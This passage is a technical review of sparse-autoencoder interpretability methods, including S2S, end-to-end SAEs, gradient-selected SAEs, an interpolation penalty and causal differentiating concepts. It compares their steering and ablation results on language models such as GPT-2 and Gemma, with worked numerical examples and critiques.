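Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven other methods on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B, using five random seeds. These are the averages for the three methods most relevant here:

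| Measure | Standard SAE | End-to-end SAE | S2S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output KL | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Ablation effect | 0.086 | 0.185 | 0.216 |
| Sentiment shift | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness gain | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Training time on Gemma-2-2B (hours) | 8.2 | 50.0 | 12.3 |

The output KL is the KL divergence from the model's original output when a method's prediction or reconstruction replaces the activation after one layer, averaged over layers. The ablation effect is the increase in this divergence when the one, two, four or eight most active latents are zeroed. The steering comparison uses the same average KL divergence for every method, 0.05 per token.

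S2S had the best result in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and steering task, and was significantly better than every other method in 12. Other methods beat it only on small models. On Pythia-160M, the end-to-end SAE was better at steering sentiment (0.158 against 0.152) and had a larger ablation effect (0.179 against 0.168). On Pythia-410M, it had a lower output KL (0.053 against 0.056).

A control experiment on GPT-2 Large supports using sparse targets. Kaneko and colleagues gave the same transcoders from the first phase the same further training, but had them predict the next activation instead of its code. These transcoders had an output KL of 0.068, compared with 0.046 for S2S, so longer training alone does not explain the second phase's benefit.

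S2S's lower output KL is still surprising, because end-to-end SAEs train directly on that quantity. S2S also has a harder task, since it must predict the result of a whole layer from the activation at one position, without the information that attention would bring from other positions. S2S may have done better because it made two passes through the training data and the end-to-end SAE made only one. Kaneko and colleagues tried a second pass for the end-to-end SAE, but they report only that it hardly changed the correspondence between layers. The truthfulness gains are also surprisingly large, and both results need replication. A gain of 0.498 on GPT-2 Large would mean about 50 percentage points more accuracy on a multiple-choice test, from a small shift in the output.

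The ablation test gives more direct evidence of whether latents are causal. Latents with large values do not necessarily have large effects, so Kaneko and colleagues also ablated active latents matched for activation size on GPT-2 Large. Ablating the most active latents had 1.52 times the effect of ablating the matched ones with S2S, and 1.37 times with the end-to-end SAE. But the test zeroes up to eight latents together and measures only the size of the change, so it does not show whether any latent has the effect its name suggests.

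S2S also makes it easier to follow a latent through the model. Multiplying the next layer's encoder by the current decoder shows how strongly each latent feeds each latent in the next layer. With S2S, the five strongest connections account for about 54% of a latent's total connection strength on average, compared with 32% for the end-to-end SAE. In GPT-2 Large, a latent active on phrases such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor in each layer from 14 to 17. In another test, one language model described 50 pairs of connected latents and a second compared the descriptions. The second model classified 72% of S2S pairs as expressing the same concept, compared with 48% for the end-to-end SAE.

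S2S trains partly for these connections, so Kaneko and colleagues treat the interventions as the main evidence. They acknowledge that equal KL divergence does not guarantee equally specific effects, that they tested steering only on English sentiment and truthfulness, and that they have not traced the full causal path of any latent.

### Whether end-to-end latents steer well

Olmo and colleagues write that end-to-end latents "appear to be less influential" than standard ones. Kaneko and colleagues' comparison seems to contradict this, because end-to-end SAEs steered better than standard SAEs on all eight models and both tasks. The choice of model does not explain the disagreement, because both groups studied GPT-2 small. On that model, steering shifted sentiment by 0.155 with the end-to-end SAE, 0.138 with a TopK SAE and 0.124 with a standard one.

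The evidence Olmo and colleagues cite comes from Lee and Heimersheim, who tested the SAEs Braun and colleagues released for layer 6 of GPT-2 small. For each test, they picked a random latent that was inactive in the text, added its decoder direction to the activation, scaled to different lengths, and measured the KL divergence from the original output. They compared SAEs with 27 to 32 active latents. Plain end-to-end latents had the smallest effects. The later-layer version's latents had smaller effects than standard ones for short edits, but the gap shrank as the edits grew. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end decoder directions are spread more evenly through activation space, so they may align less with the directions the model is sensitive to.

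They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal sparsity may be unfair. For all three types, latents from sparser SAEs had larger effects. A standard SAE needs about 69 active latents to preserve the output as well as the plain end-to-end SAE does with 27.5, so a comparison at equal output quality would probably narrow the gap and might reverse it.

More importantly, the two studies measured different things. Lee and Heimersheim made edits of equal length and measured the total change in the output. Kaneko and colleagues made edits that changed the output by the same amount and measured progress towards a target. A latent can do worse on the first test and better on the second. Using the earlier approximation for small edits, let g be the effect on the target per unit of length, and let the KL divergence for an edit of length α be ½Fα². Here are two hypothetical latents:

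| | Standard latent | End-to-end latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| F | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| KL divergence at length 5 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| Effect on target at length 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Effect on target at a KL divergence of 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The standard latent affects both the output and the target more when the edits have equal length, but the end-to-end latent steers better at equal divergence because it causes less unrelated change. The comparison at equal divergence is usually more relevant for steering, since the user can choose the length of the edit.

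Olmo and colleagues' own measurements also count against a general claim that end-to-end latents are weak. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they measured how quickly the prediction loss changes along decoder directions, using three groups of 30 latents from an end-to-end SAE and three matching groups from a TopK SAE. On average, the loss changed 2%, 8% and 45% faster for the end-to-end groups than for the corresponding TopK groups. These rates apply only to very small edits, and the samples are small.

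The steering results from Kaneko and colleagues suggest that end-to-end dictionaries, taken as a whole, are better for steering, but they do not show that a person could pick one end-to-end latent by its label and get the expected effect. Kaneko and colleagues steered with a combination of many latents in every layer, weighting each latent by how much its average value differed between positive and negative examples. Such a combination can steer well even if most of its latents do little or have misleading names. Testing individual labels would require steering with single labelled latents from both kinds of SAE at equal KL divergence, which none of these studies did.

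## Using gradients to decide which latents are active in training

Unlike end-to-end training, Olmo and colleagues' method keeps the ordinary reconstruction loss and changes which latents are active. Their *gradient SAE* is a TopK SAE that favours latents with a large estimated effect on the model's prediction loss. On GPT-2 small, these latents were much better on average than ordinary TopK latents at steering the model towards their associated tokens, mainly because fewer of them had no effect.

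### The length of an error and its effect

Squared error treats two reconstruction errors of the same length as equally bad. To test whether length predicts the damage, Olmo and colleagues added random vectors to GPT-2's activations and measured how much the prediction loss changed. The correlation between length and change was generally weak, and the effect of a vector could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude with its direction. A first-order estimate did better, especially for short vectors and in later layers:

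|∇L(x) · δ|

Here L(x) is the prediction loss as a function of the activation x, and δ is the added vector.

The test probably exaggerates the gradient's advantage for choosing latents. It combines many tokens, and the loss is more sensitive at some tokens than at others. Unlike a vector's length, a gradient reflects this difference. But an SAE chooses between latents on one token at a time, where only the differences between directions matter. The range of lengths was also limited, with the longest vectors about 14 times as long as the shortest.

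Lee and Heimersheim found that completely random directions affect GPT-2's output less than random directions with the same covariance as real activations. The effects of SAE reconstruction errors were generally closer to those of the covariance-matched directions than to those of the completely random ones.

Olmo and colleagues also report that, from layer 3 onwards, the loss changes faster along the difference between two real activations than along either kind of random direction. Such a difference should be a combination of features, so they infer that the model is especially sensitive to features. But when Lee and Heimersheim made larger edits at layer 6, they found almost no gap between real differences and random directions with matching covariance. The unequal effects of equally long errors are therefore stronger support for gradient SAEs than a special sensitivity to features.

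### The selection rule

Where TopK ranks latents by value, a gradient SAE keeps the k latents with the largest scores:

s_j = z_j + β z_j |d_j · ∇L(x)|

Here z_j is the latent's value before selection, d_j is its decoder direction, and β sets the weight of the gradient. The second term is β times the size of the latent's attribution for ablation to zero. The absolute value gives a latent the same bonus whether removing it would raise or lower the loss. The scores only determine which latents are selected, and those latents keep their original values.

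Suppose that β = 10 and three latents compete for one place:

| Latent | Value | Projected gradient (absolute) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 3 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 11 |

TopK would keep the first latent, but the gradient SAE keeps the third. If the activation is exactly 5d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ and the three directions are perpendicular unit vectors, keeping the third latent instead of the first raises the squared error from 10 to 34. But it lowers the upper bound on the omitted part's estimated effect on the loss from 1.3 to 0.3.

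Olmo and colleagues used β = 100,000. The loss changed by only about 0.00002 to 0.00003 per unit along the latents' decoder directions, so even with this large β, the gradient term was typically two to three times as large as the latent's value. The right β depends on the scale of the activations, so this value may not transfer to another model. When β was too large, the reconstructions and the model's predictions got worse.

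Training still minimizes squared error, and the gradient influences the dictionary only through the selection of active latents. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the selected latents, and training updates only those latents' encoder vectors. Latents along influential directions are active more often, so training adjusts them more often. Olmo and colleagues preferred this to including the gradient in the loss, which they found unstable and computationally demanding.

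However, the squared error can work against the selection. In the example, the SAE omits 5d₁ + 3d₂, so the next update turns the third latent's decoder direction towards that part, most of which has no effect on the model's loss. If the direction turns far enough, the latent's score falls and another latent may replace it, but the SAE's training loss never directly favours latents that remain influential. The rule also makes no difference when latents don't compete to be active. The single latent in the earlier toy example is always active, so it still learns the high-variance coordinate that doesn't affect the output.

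### Results on GPT-2

For the main comparison, Olmo and colleagues trained SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 small on about 14 million tokens. At equal sparsity, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and added slightly less prediction loss, particularly when more latents were active. This advantage grew with dictionary size and also appeared in larger versions of GPT-2.

Gradient SAEs also had fewer dead latents than TopK SAEs:

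| Active latents per token | Gradient SAE | TopK | End-to-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% | 87% |
| 10 | 71% | 81% | 68% |
| 32 | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| 64 | 19% | 26% | 16% |

The paper states that gradient SAEs have fewer dead latents than other architectures, but the end-to-end SAE had as few or fewer at every sparsity. The paper also counts any latent that was inactive for five consecutive batches as dead, so some of these latents may activate only rarely.

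The steering result is more striking. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues took the tokens at the top of its logit-lens list, steered with the latent at various strengths and measured how much probability those tokens gained. The average gain was more than five times as large with gradient SAEs as with TopK SAEs. The edits had the same norm but not necessarily the same KL divergence, so those from gradient SAEs could have disturbed the output more in general. That is unlikely to explain the result, however, because other tokens gained less.

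In one example, they steered with a latent for "AI" from each type of SAE at layer 5. The gradient SAE's latent promoted AI-related tokens more, but tokens outside the associated set still gained a total probability of 0.73, compared with 0.90 for the TopK latent. The edit had a length of 100, more than the average distance of 82 that Lee and Heimersheim measured between two activations at about the same point in the model, so a large effect on unrelated tokens is unsurprising.

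The selection rule may also favour latents that do well on this test. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 for the true next token and p for any other, where p is the token's probability. A latent that directly raises the next token's logit will therefore often have a large projected gradient. It should also do well on the test, which counts the probability of tokens on the latent's logit-lens list.

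The two types of SAE differ much less in their latents' general influence on the loss. Olmo and colleagues measured this with the test they also ran on end-to-end latents. Compared with TopK's directions, the loss changed 5% more slowly along the gradient SAE's directions for the latents least similar to their nearest neighbours, 10% faster for the middle group and 21% faster for the most similar. The fivefold gain therefore probably reflects an effect on particular tokens more than greater influence in general. They acknowledge that better steering of tokens may not carry over to more abstract behaviours.

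### Fewer latents without an effect

Olmo and colleagues plotted the effects of 1,000 latents from each SAE, using ten texts per latent and edits of length 50, to find out why the gradient SAE had a higher average effect than the TopK SAE. The strongest latents were about equally strong in both. The gradient SAE's average was higher because fewer of its latents had almost no effect on their associated tokens.

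They take this as evidence against a Goodhart's law problem, since the rule did not produce latents with unnaturally large effects. That is reasonable with respect to effect size, but a latent with effects of ordinary size could still fail to match a feature.

The plot also suggests that filtering an ordinary dictionary could recover much of the gain in average effect. For example, if 10% of the latents in a TopK SAE and 50% of those in a gradient SAE each added 0.2 to the probability of their associated tokens, and the rest added nothing, the averages would be 0.02 and 0.10. If a perfect filter then removed the inert latents from both dictionaries, both averages would be 0.2.

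If each dictionary had 10,000 latents, filtering would still leave only 1,000 from the TopK SAE, compared with 5,000 from the gradient SAE. The larger set is more likely to contain a latent for a particular concept, unless many of its latents are near-duplicates. Many may be, because gradient SAEs' decoder directions were more similar to their nearest neighbours on average, and the most similar ones tended to lie where the loss was most sensitive.

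Real filters are also imperfect. In Arad and colleagues' test on Gemma 2, the strictest output-score filter roughly doubled the number of associated tokens in the generated text. This isn't directly comparable with the fivefold gain, because the models and measures were different. Guo and colleagues used gradients to choose among latents that a correlational method had already selected from ordinary dictionaries. Attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the correlational score, so gradients can help find effective latents without any change to training.

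Olmo and colleagues did not compare their SAEs with a filtered TopK SAE. A fair test would filter both dictionaries on one set of prompts, then count how many distinct concepts each dictionary could steer on a second set at equal KL divergence.

The names GradSAE and gradient SAE can be confused. GradSAE, from Shu and colleagues, only ranks the latents of a trained SAE, whereas a gradient SAE uses gradients while it learns the dictionary. Like GradSAE, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use attribution to analyse a model's behaviour.

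### Dependence on the true next token

The selection rule needs a backward pass and the actual next token, because the prediction loss depends on that token. Olmo and colleagues use the same rule to run the SAE after training, so both are still needed then. They found that the extra computation added little to the resources needed for training on GPT-2.

The next token is a bigger problem, because the true next token does not exist yet when a model is generating text. One could sample a token from the model's predictions or go back to ordinary TopK, but the SAE would then select latents by a different rule than in training. Olmo and colleagues report no test of either option. Steering is unaffected because it needs only a decoder direction, but monitoring requires knowing which latents are active.

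The rule also gives the SAE information about the true next word that the activation does not contain. Suppose a model gives "dog", "man" and "house" a probability of one third each, and three latents with the value 2 each add 2 to the logit of a different word. If only one latent can be active, the gradient rule always selects the one for the true next word, because the loss is twice as sensitive to that word's logit as to either of the others. The reconstruction then gives the true word a probability of 79%, and the loss falls from 1.10 to 0.24, so the SAE seems to predict better than the model it is supposed to explain.

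TopK does not favour any of these latents. If it picks one at random, the average loss is 1.57. But the KL divergence from the model's original output is 0.47 whichever latent is active, so no reconstruction is more faithful to the model than another. Some of the gradient SAE's advantage in prediction loss may therefore come from access to the answer. Measuring the KL divergence would be a fairer test.

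The same problem can affect labels. A latent may be active after "old" only when the next word is "dog", so a label based on its top-activating texts may reflect a word the model has not yet processed.

### What the gradient misses

The gradient approximates the effect of small changes, but removing a latent can be a large change. Suppose only two words are possible, and one latent accounts for the correct word's entire logit lead of 8. The model is almost certain of the answer, so the loss is nearly flat. Ablating the latent raises the loss by 0.69, but the gradient estimate is only 0.003. On tokens like this, the gradient bonus is small for every latent, including the one responsible for the model's confidence.

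In real models, the estimate is often better than this. Marks and colleagues found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that gradient estimates of latents' effects were generally good but sometimes too low. The main exceptions were in the first MLP and the residual stream of early layers. Averaging gradients at several points along the edit improved the estimates considerably, but doing this during training would require several backward passes per step. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that flat regions could make their rule inaccurate. They suggest using higher-order derivatives, but do not know how to do so efficiently.

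Even an accurate estimate would not show that a latent has a meaningful effect. The loss can be sensitive to a direction because editing along it damages the model's computation. Human raters found gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable, but they judged each latent only by the texts that activate it, as in the comparison with end-to-end latents.

Evidence from other methods supports using gradients for interventions when the desired change is known. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, constructed directions for concepts chosen in advance, using pairs of outputs such as "she" and "he" in the same context. Across ten language models and 15 tasks, directions based on gradients were generally best for changing the output, and those based on activation values were best for detecting the concept. This supports gradient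 SAEs only indirectly, because Drechsel and Herbold's gradients compare two specified outputs, whereas the absolute gradient of the prediction loss does not indicate which change is wanted.

### Later methods without a gradient at every token

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the steering result, but later work has used gradients to shape dictionaries in other ways. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use them between rounds of training. After each round, they score the latents in the smallest nested dictionary by

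A_j = 99th percentile of |z_j (d_j · ∇L(x))|

where the percentile is over tokens and d_j has length one. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze those latents' encoder vectors, and retrain everything else from scratch. The finished SAE does not need gradients or the next token to run.

After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, they kept the 197 latents, from a dictionary of about 65,000, that were selected in both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around these latents' encoder vectors improved on several SAEBench measures, including RAVEL, but automated interpretability scores fell sharply in the sparsest SAEs. When they used 197 random encoder vectors instead, the SAEs almost stopped using them during training. This shows that the chosen vectors were useful for reconstruction, but not that the gradient was needed to find them. Selecting latents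 by activation alone would have been a better control.

Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, apply gradient information before training. They estimate how a small change in the residual stream affects its final state, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, whose singular vectors show which directions the rest of the model amplifies most on average. For Gemma-2-2B, they keep the top 1,536 of 2,304 directions and train the SAE on

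x_live = V Vᵀ x

where the columns of V are the directions they keep. Training then never sees the variation in the other 768 directions, and neither the training loss nor the finished SAE depends on the true next token.

Averaging may discard a direction that the model uses. If the direction raises some part of the final state in half of the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. This could be a common problem, since the effects of latents often vary between prompts. In tests of how well latents detect concepts, the projection helped the paper's own type of SAE slightly when a probe could use very few latents, but not when it could use more. These tests did not measure whether the projection reduces the number of inert latents.

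## A training penalty based on interpolating between tokens

After finding accurately labelled latents that seemed to have no effect, Menon and colleagues tried to train better ones by adding a penalty that compares the outputs for two tokens in the same string. The penalty rewards outputs that change in a straight line as one token's code turns into the other's, but doesn't directly reward latents for having an effect. With the penalty, clamping a single latent in the English grammar changed the generated text in the predicted way.

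### Pairs as weak supervision

The idea comes from work on images. In the earlier example, nobody can tell from single images whether the true factors are a and b or the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Pairs of images can settle this if usually only one true factor changes within a pair. Changing either a or b alone changes both mixtures, so training that favours fewer changes will select a and b. Researchers call this *weak supervision*, because the pairing provides information about the factors even though nobody has labelled them.

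In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider pairs of images that share some factors, such as two views of a robot arm in which only some joints have moved. They prove that knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones, is enough to separate the factors. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that each image determines its factors, and that which factors are shared varies enough from pair to pair. Their practical method treats the latent coordinates that differ least within a pair as shared and gives both images the same values for them.

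In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), Klindt, Schott and colleagues used neighbouring video frames as pairs. They measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects, and found that most were small and a few were large. They proved that a model that assumes this pattern can recover the true factors, up to their order and sign, if the assumption matches the data.

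Menon and colleagues treat the tokens of a string like the frames of a video. But both image methods constrain the code, favouring codes that stay mostly the same within a pair. The new penalty constrains the output, so neither proof applies to it.

### The penalty

For a token with code z, training finds the token in the same string with the nearest code, z′. It draws a random share m between 0 and 1, mixes the two codes in that proportion, decodes the result and runs the rest of the model. If g(z) stands for the logits that a code produces, the penalty is

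P = MSE(g(m z + (1 − m) z′), m g(z) + (1 − m) g(z′))

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits. The full loss is

reconstruction loss + α · sparsity penalty + β · P

Menon and colleagues did not want to reward any large change in the output, because that could make the latents less disentangled. They chose the nearest token so that the mix would change the code slightly instead of overwriting it.

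Suppose a code is a single number and g(z) = z². Mixing the codes 1 and 3 equally gives 2, and g(2) = 4. The separate outputs are g(1) = 1 and g(3) = 9, and mixing them equally gives 5, so the penalty is (4 − 5)² = 1. If g(z) = 3z instead, the output of the mixed code and the mix of the separate outputs are both 6, so the penalty is 0.

For g(z) = z², the difference before squaring is m(1 − m)(z − z′)², so it shrinks quickly as the codes get closer. With codes 1 and 1.1 and equal mixing, the penalty is about 0.000006. In the English grammar, the nearest code will often belong to a word with the same part of speech, or to the same word, so many pairs probably have little influence on training.

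### Linearity and having an effect

The penalty is zero for every pair if the output is linear in the code. It is also zero if g is constant, in which case no latent has any effect. Another part of the loss must therefore reward latents for having an effect.

The reconstruction loss is the likeliest source. Different tokens have different activations and usually lead to different predictions, so an SAE that reconstructs them well cannot give every token the same output. If g is also linear, the difference between two outputs is

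g(z) − g(z′) = Σ_j (z_j − z′_j) w_j

where w_j is the change in the logits for each unit of latent j. If the outputs differ, at least one latent that differs between the tokens must have an effect. Sparsity limits the number of such latents, which might concentrate the effect in a few of them. But a latent with w_j = 0 adds nothing to the penalty, so inert latents can remain.

The penalty also can't choose directly between different ways of dividing an activation among latents. The decoder only adds up directions and a constant, so decoding a mix of two codes gives the same mix of the two reconstructions:

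D(m z + (1 − m) z′) = m x̂ + (1 − m) x̂′

Two dictionaries with the same reconstructions and the same pairs therefore get the same penalty. End-to-end training has the same limitation. If the reconstructions were perfect, the penalty for a given pair would depend only on the language model, so changing the SAE could not lower it.

The penalty can still affect training by changing the reconstructions. In the earlier example, two latents are both 1 on French text and the output is the smaller of their sum and 1, so ablating either one changes nothing. Suppose also that both are 0 on other text and that each writes one unit along the same direction. Mixing a French token equally with a non-French one gives an output of 1, while the average of their separate outputs is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. The SAE can reduce the penalty to zero by halving both contributions, and ablating one latent then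 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5.

The latent now looks causal, but this is because the SAE reconstructs 1 unit where the model's real activation has 2. If the SAE error term is kept, ablating the latent removes half a unit from the real activation, and the output stays at 1. Menon and colleagues discard the error term when they clamp latents, so they cannot rule out this explanation for their positive results. Repeating the clamps with the error term in place would test it.

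### Clamping in the English grammar

With the penalty, Menon and colleagues again found latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. They clamped them in the same way as the standard latents. The grammar predicts a different effect for each:

| Latent | What can follow the word | Predicted effect of a high value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjective | Only a noun | More nouns |
| Verb | Anything except another verb | Fewer verbs |
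| Adverb | A conjunction, another adverb or the end of the sentence | More conjunctions and adverbs |

The text changed as predicted in all three cases. Clamping a group of latents was not always necessary, since clamping a single adjective latent made nouns more common. This is much better evidence than a large KL divergence would be, because the predictions specify which words should change and in which direction.

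It is less clear why the latents of a standard SAE failed the same test. Menon and colleagues scaled each clamp to the latent's maximum, so the edits in the two kinds of SAE may have had different lengths. If the penalty produced latents that contribute more to the activation, clamping them would have a larger effect for that reason alone. Comparing the two kinds of SAE at equal edit length, and again at equal KL divergence, would help separate the explanations.

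The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of parts of speech shifted. Menon and colleagues connect this with the difficulty of disentangling correlated properties, and with the loss of coherence when people steer larger models. But the test itself causes some of the fall, because clamping the adjective latent at every token makes nouns more likely everywhere, including after another noun, where the grammar forbids them. Even a latent with exactly the predicted effect would produce ungrammatical sentences. Clamping it only at verbs would be a fairer test, because the grammar allows nouns and several other kinds of word after a verb.

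### The missing parts of speech

Standard SAEs also had a latent for conjunctions, but SAEs trained with the penalty had none for conjunctions, nouns or pronouns. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's preference for linearity. Attention is highly nonlinear because it involves softmax functions, while an MLP has only one nonlinear step. The penalty should therefore favour latents that act through the second block's MLP over those that act through its attention.

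Adjectives, verbs and adverbs fit this account because the words that may follow them don't depend on the rest of the sentence. But the words that may follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, and the words that may follow a conjunction depend on whether it joins noun phrases or verb phrases. The model has to use attention to get this information.

Menon and colleagues say that the whole next-token distribution is fixed for the first three, but this is strictly true only of adjectives. Under the grammar's rules, a sentence is less likely to end after "ran" in "dogs bark and ran" than after "bark" in "dogs bark", because either the second verb phrase or the combined one could continue. The explanation still works if the claim is only roughly true, because the set of allowed words is the same in both places.

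They tested the explanation by clamping an adjective latent to its maximum and tracing the change through the second block. For an input x, the block computes

x + attn(x) + MLP(x + attn(x))

They let the change reach one part of this sum at a time and measured the KL divergence from the clean output and from the fully clamped one:

| Part that changes | KL from clean output | KL from clamped output |
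| --- | --- | --- |
| First term, x | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Second term, attention | 0.00009 | 1.38 |
| Third term, MLP | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| MLP, through its attention input only | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| MLP, through its direct input only | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

The first three rows support the explanation, because changing the MLP's output reproduces nearly the whole effect. The last two rows contradict it, because they show almost no effect through the MLP's direct input and almost the full effect through attention. Menon and colleagues predicted the opposite, but they write that the results are as expected.

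The last two rows may be in the wrong order. If the order is correct, the penalty may still favour linear effects, but not by avoiding attention. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors from different positions. If a clamp changes all these vectors by the same amount and the weights stay the same, the average changes by that amount too. Attention can therefore pass on a uniform change linearly, even though it is nonlinear in general.

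In Expr and Dyck-2, the penalised SAEs had no interpretable latents. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the languages' dependence on counters and stacks, which attention implements, so the penalty discourages the latents that matter most. This is plausible, but it treats two roles of attention as one. The first block's attention may compute a count, whereas the penalty depends on how the second block uses it, and that effect could still be roughly linear. Failure in two of three languages is still a serious limitation, and Menon and colleagues present the method only as a proof of concept.

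### Causal differentiating concepts

Another approach starts from a behaviour and looks for the concepts that must change for the behaviour to change. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that judges from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. In this example, the model usually answers yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones, but for medium-income occupations it answers yes more often for men. Its behaviour therefore falls into four classes, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

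A concept is a *causal differentiating concept* for two classes if it is the only concept that can change an example's class when its value is replaced with the value from an example of the other class. Gender is the differentiating concept for the two medium-income classes, and occupation is the one for the high and low classes. Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept is the differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes, and that the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts.

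Their method trains a small network that turns the language model's final-layer activation into a short vector u, with one entry for each concept. Its loss has two parts:

- A linear classifier must predict the behaviour class from u. This part is the usual cross-entropy loss.
- For classes k and l, the method guesses a vector δ_kl with only one nonzero entry and looks for a pair of examples that differ by it. This part is the smallest value of ‖u_l − u_k − δ_kl‖² among the sampled pairs.

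The guessed vectors must together cover every entry of u. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under the two assumptions, the first part recovers the concepts up to an affine transformation (a linear mixing plus a constant), and the second removes the mixing, leaving only the concepts' order and scale unknown. The method needs the behaviour classes and the number of concepts, but no labels for the concepts.

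The two assumptions conflict in the salary example if the concepts are continuous. With linear log-odds, the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the difference between their weight vectors. If only occupation separates the high class from each of the medium classes, both differences lie along the occupation axis. The difference between the two medium classes' weight vectors then lies along it too, so gender cannot separate them. The assumptions can still hold approximately. On artificial data with the same four classes, the correlation between learned and true concepts was 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for two baselines without the second part of the loss.

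Goyal and colleagues then used real biographies and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, but simulated the salary judgements from the recorded gender and occupation. Their method reached a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the better baseline and 0.51 for a pair of SAE latents. The comparison with SAEs favours their method because it trains on the behaviour classes and SAEs do not. Goyal and colleagues also chose the method's settings by how well it separated the known concepts on validation data, which would be impossible if the concepts were unknown. Because the judgements were simulated, the experiment cannot show that Llama's own output depends on the recovered concepts.

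Goyal and colleagues did use the model's behaviour in a case study, where they divided harmful, harmless and only apparently harmful prompts into three classes by Llama's probability of refusing, and learned a vector with two entries. The three kinds of prompt formed groups that differed along one axis at a time, and they interpret the axes as harmfulness and topic. Results for Qwen-7B were similar. However, they did not test whether changing either entry affects refusals, and they leave steering to future work. The learned network reads activations but provides no decoder direction for writing back to them, so its latents cannot be clamped in the usual way.

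### Pairing in large language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the interpolation penalty on a large language model. The closest experiments use pairs but change other parts of training.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with a loss that makes 20% of the latents take similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. In a steering test with 30 concepts, these SAEs gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and keeping the text coherent than the other SAEs tested. Steering with the other SAEs' latents often made the model repeat a word.

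The loss contains no term for the model's output, so this is not evidence for Menon and colleagues' penalty. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that latents active throughout a passage suit steering because steering usually adds the same direction at every token. Such latents also tend to represent topics rather than particular words, which would make repetition less likely.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of whole texts. Its autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the two texts' final-layer activations from a code with few nonzero entries, each meant to represent one concept that changed. The paper proves that the autoencoder recovers the concepts up to order and scale if activations are linear in the concepts, the concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions,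 and no two of them always change together.

On Gemma-2-2B, the correlation with known concepts was 0.90 for a dataset with two correlated concepts, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope. The advantage was much smaller on more natural data, at 0.76 against 0.74 for truthfulness and 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal. Joshi and colleagues also added the direction most correlated with gender to the last layer as the model generated text. The model switched to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with GemmaScope. This shows a causal effect on the output, but only normalization and the unembedding come after the edit, so the test does not show that earlier layers use the direction. Equal steering strengths also need not produce equal KL divergence.

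A better measure for such edits is how far they move the output towards a stated target. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), which also decomposes differences between paired activations, uses

R = 1 − KL(p_target ‖ p_edited) / KL(p_target ‖ p_original)

R is 1 if the edited output matches the target, 0 if the edit leaves the output equally far from the target, and negative if the edit moves it further away. Researchers could also use R to test the interpolation penalty, with the paired token's output as the target. Changing one latent at a time from its value in z to its value in z′ would show how much of the difference in output each latent accounts for.

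It is also possible to reward an effect directly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains interventions for properties, such as refusal, that no particular output token identifies. It first finds directions v_s at later layers and positions that separate texts with the property from texts without it. The loss is then

Σ_s max(0, μ_s − v_s · h_s)

where h_s is the later activation after the intervention and μ_s is the average value of v_s · h_s in texts with the property. An intervention that changes nothing leaves the loss high on texts without the property, whereas a constant output would satisfy the interpolation penalty perfectly. The cost is that someone must choose the property in advance and supply examples of it, which SAEs are meant to make unnecessary.
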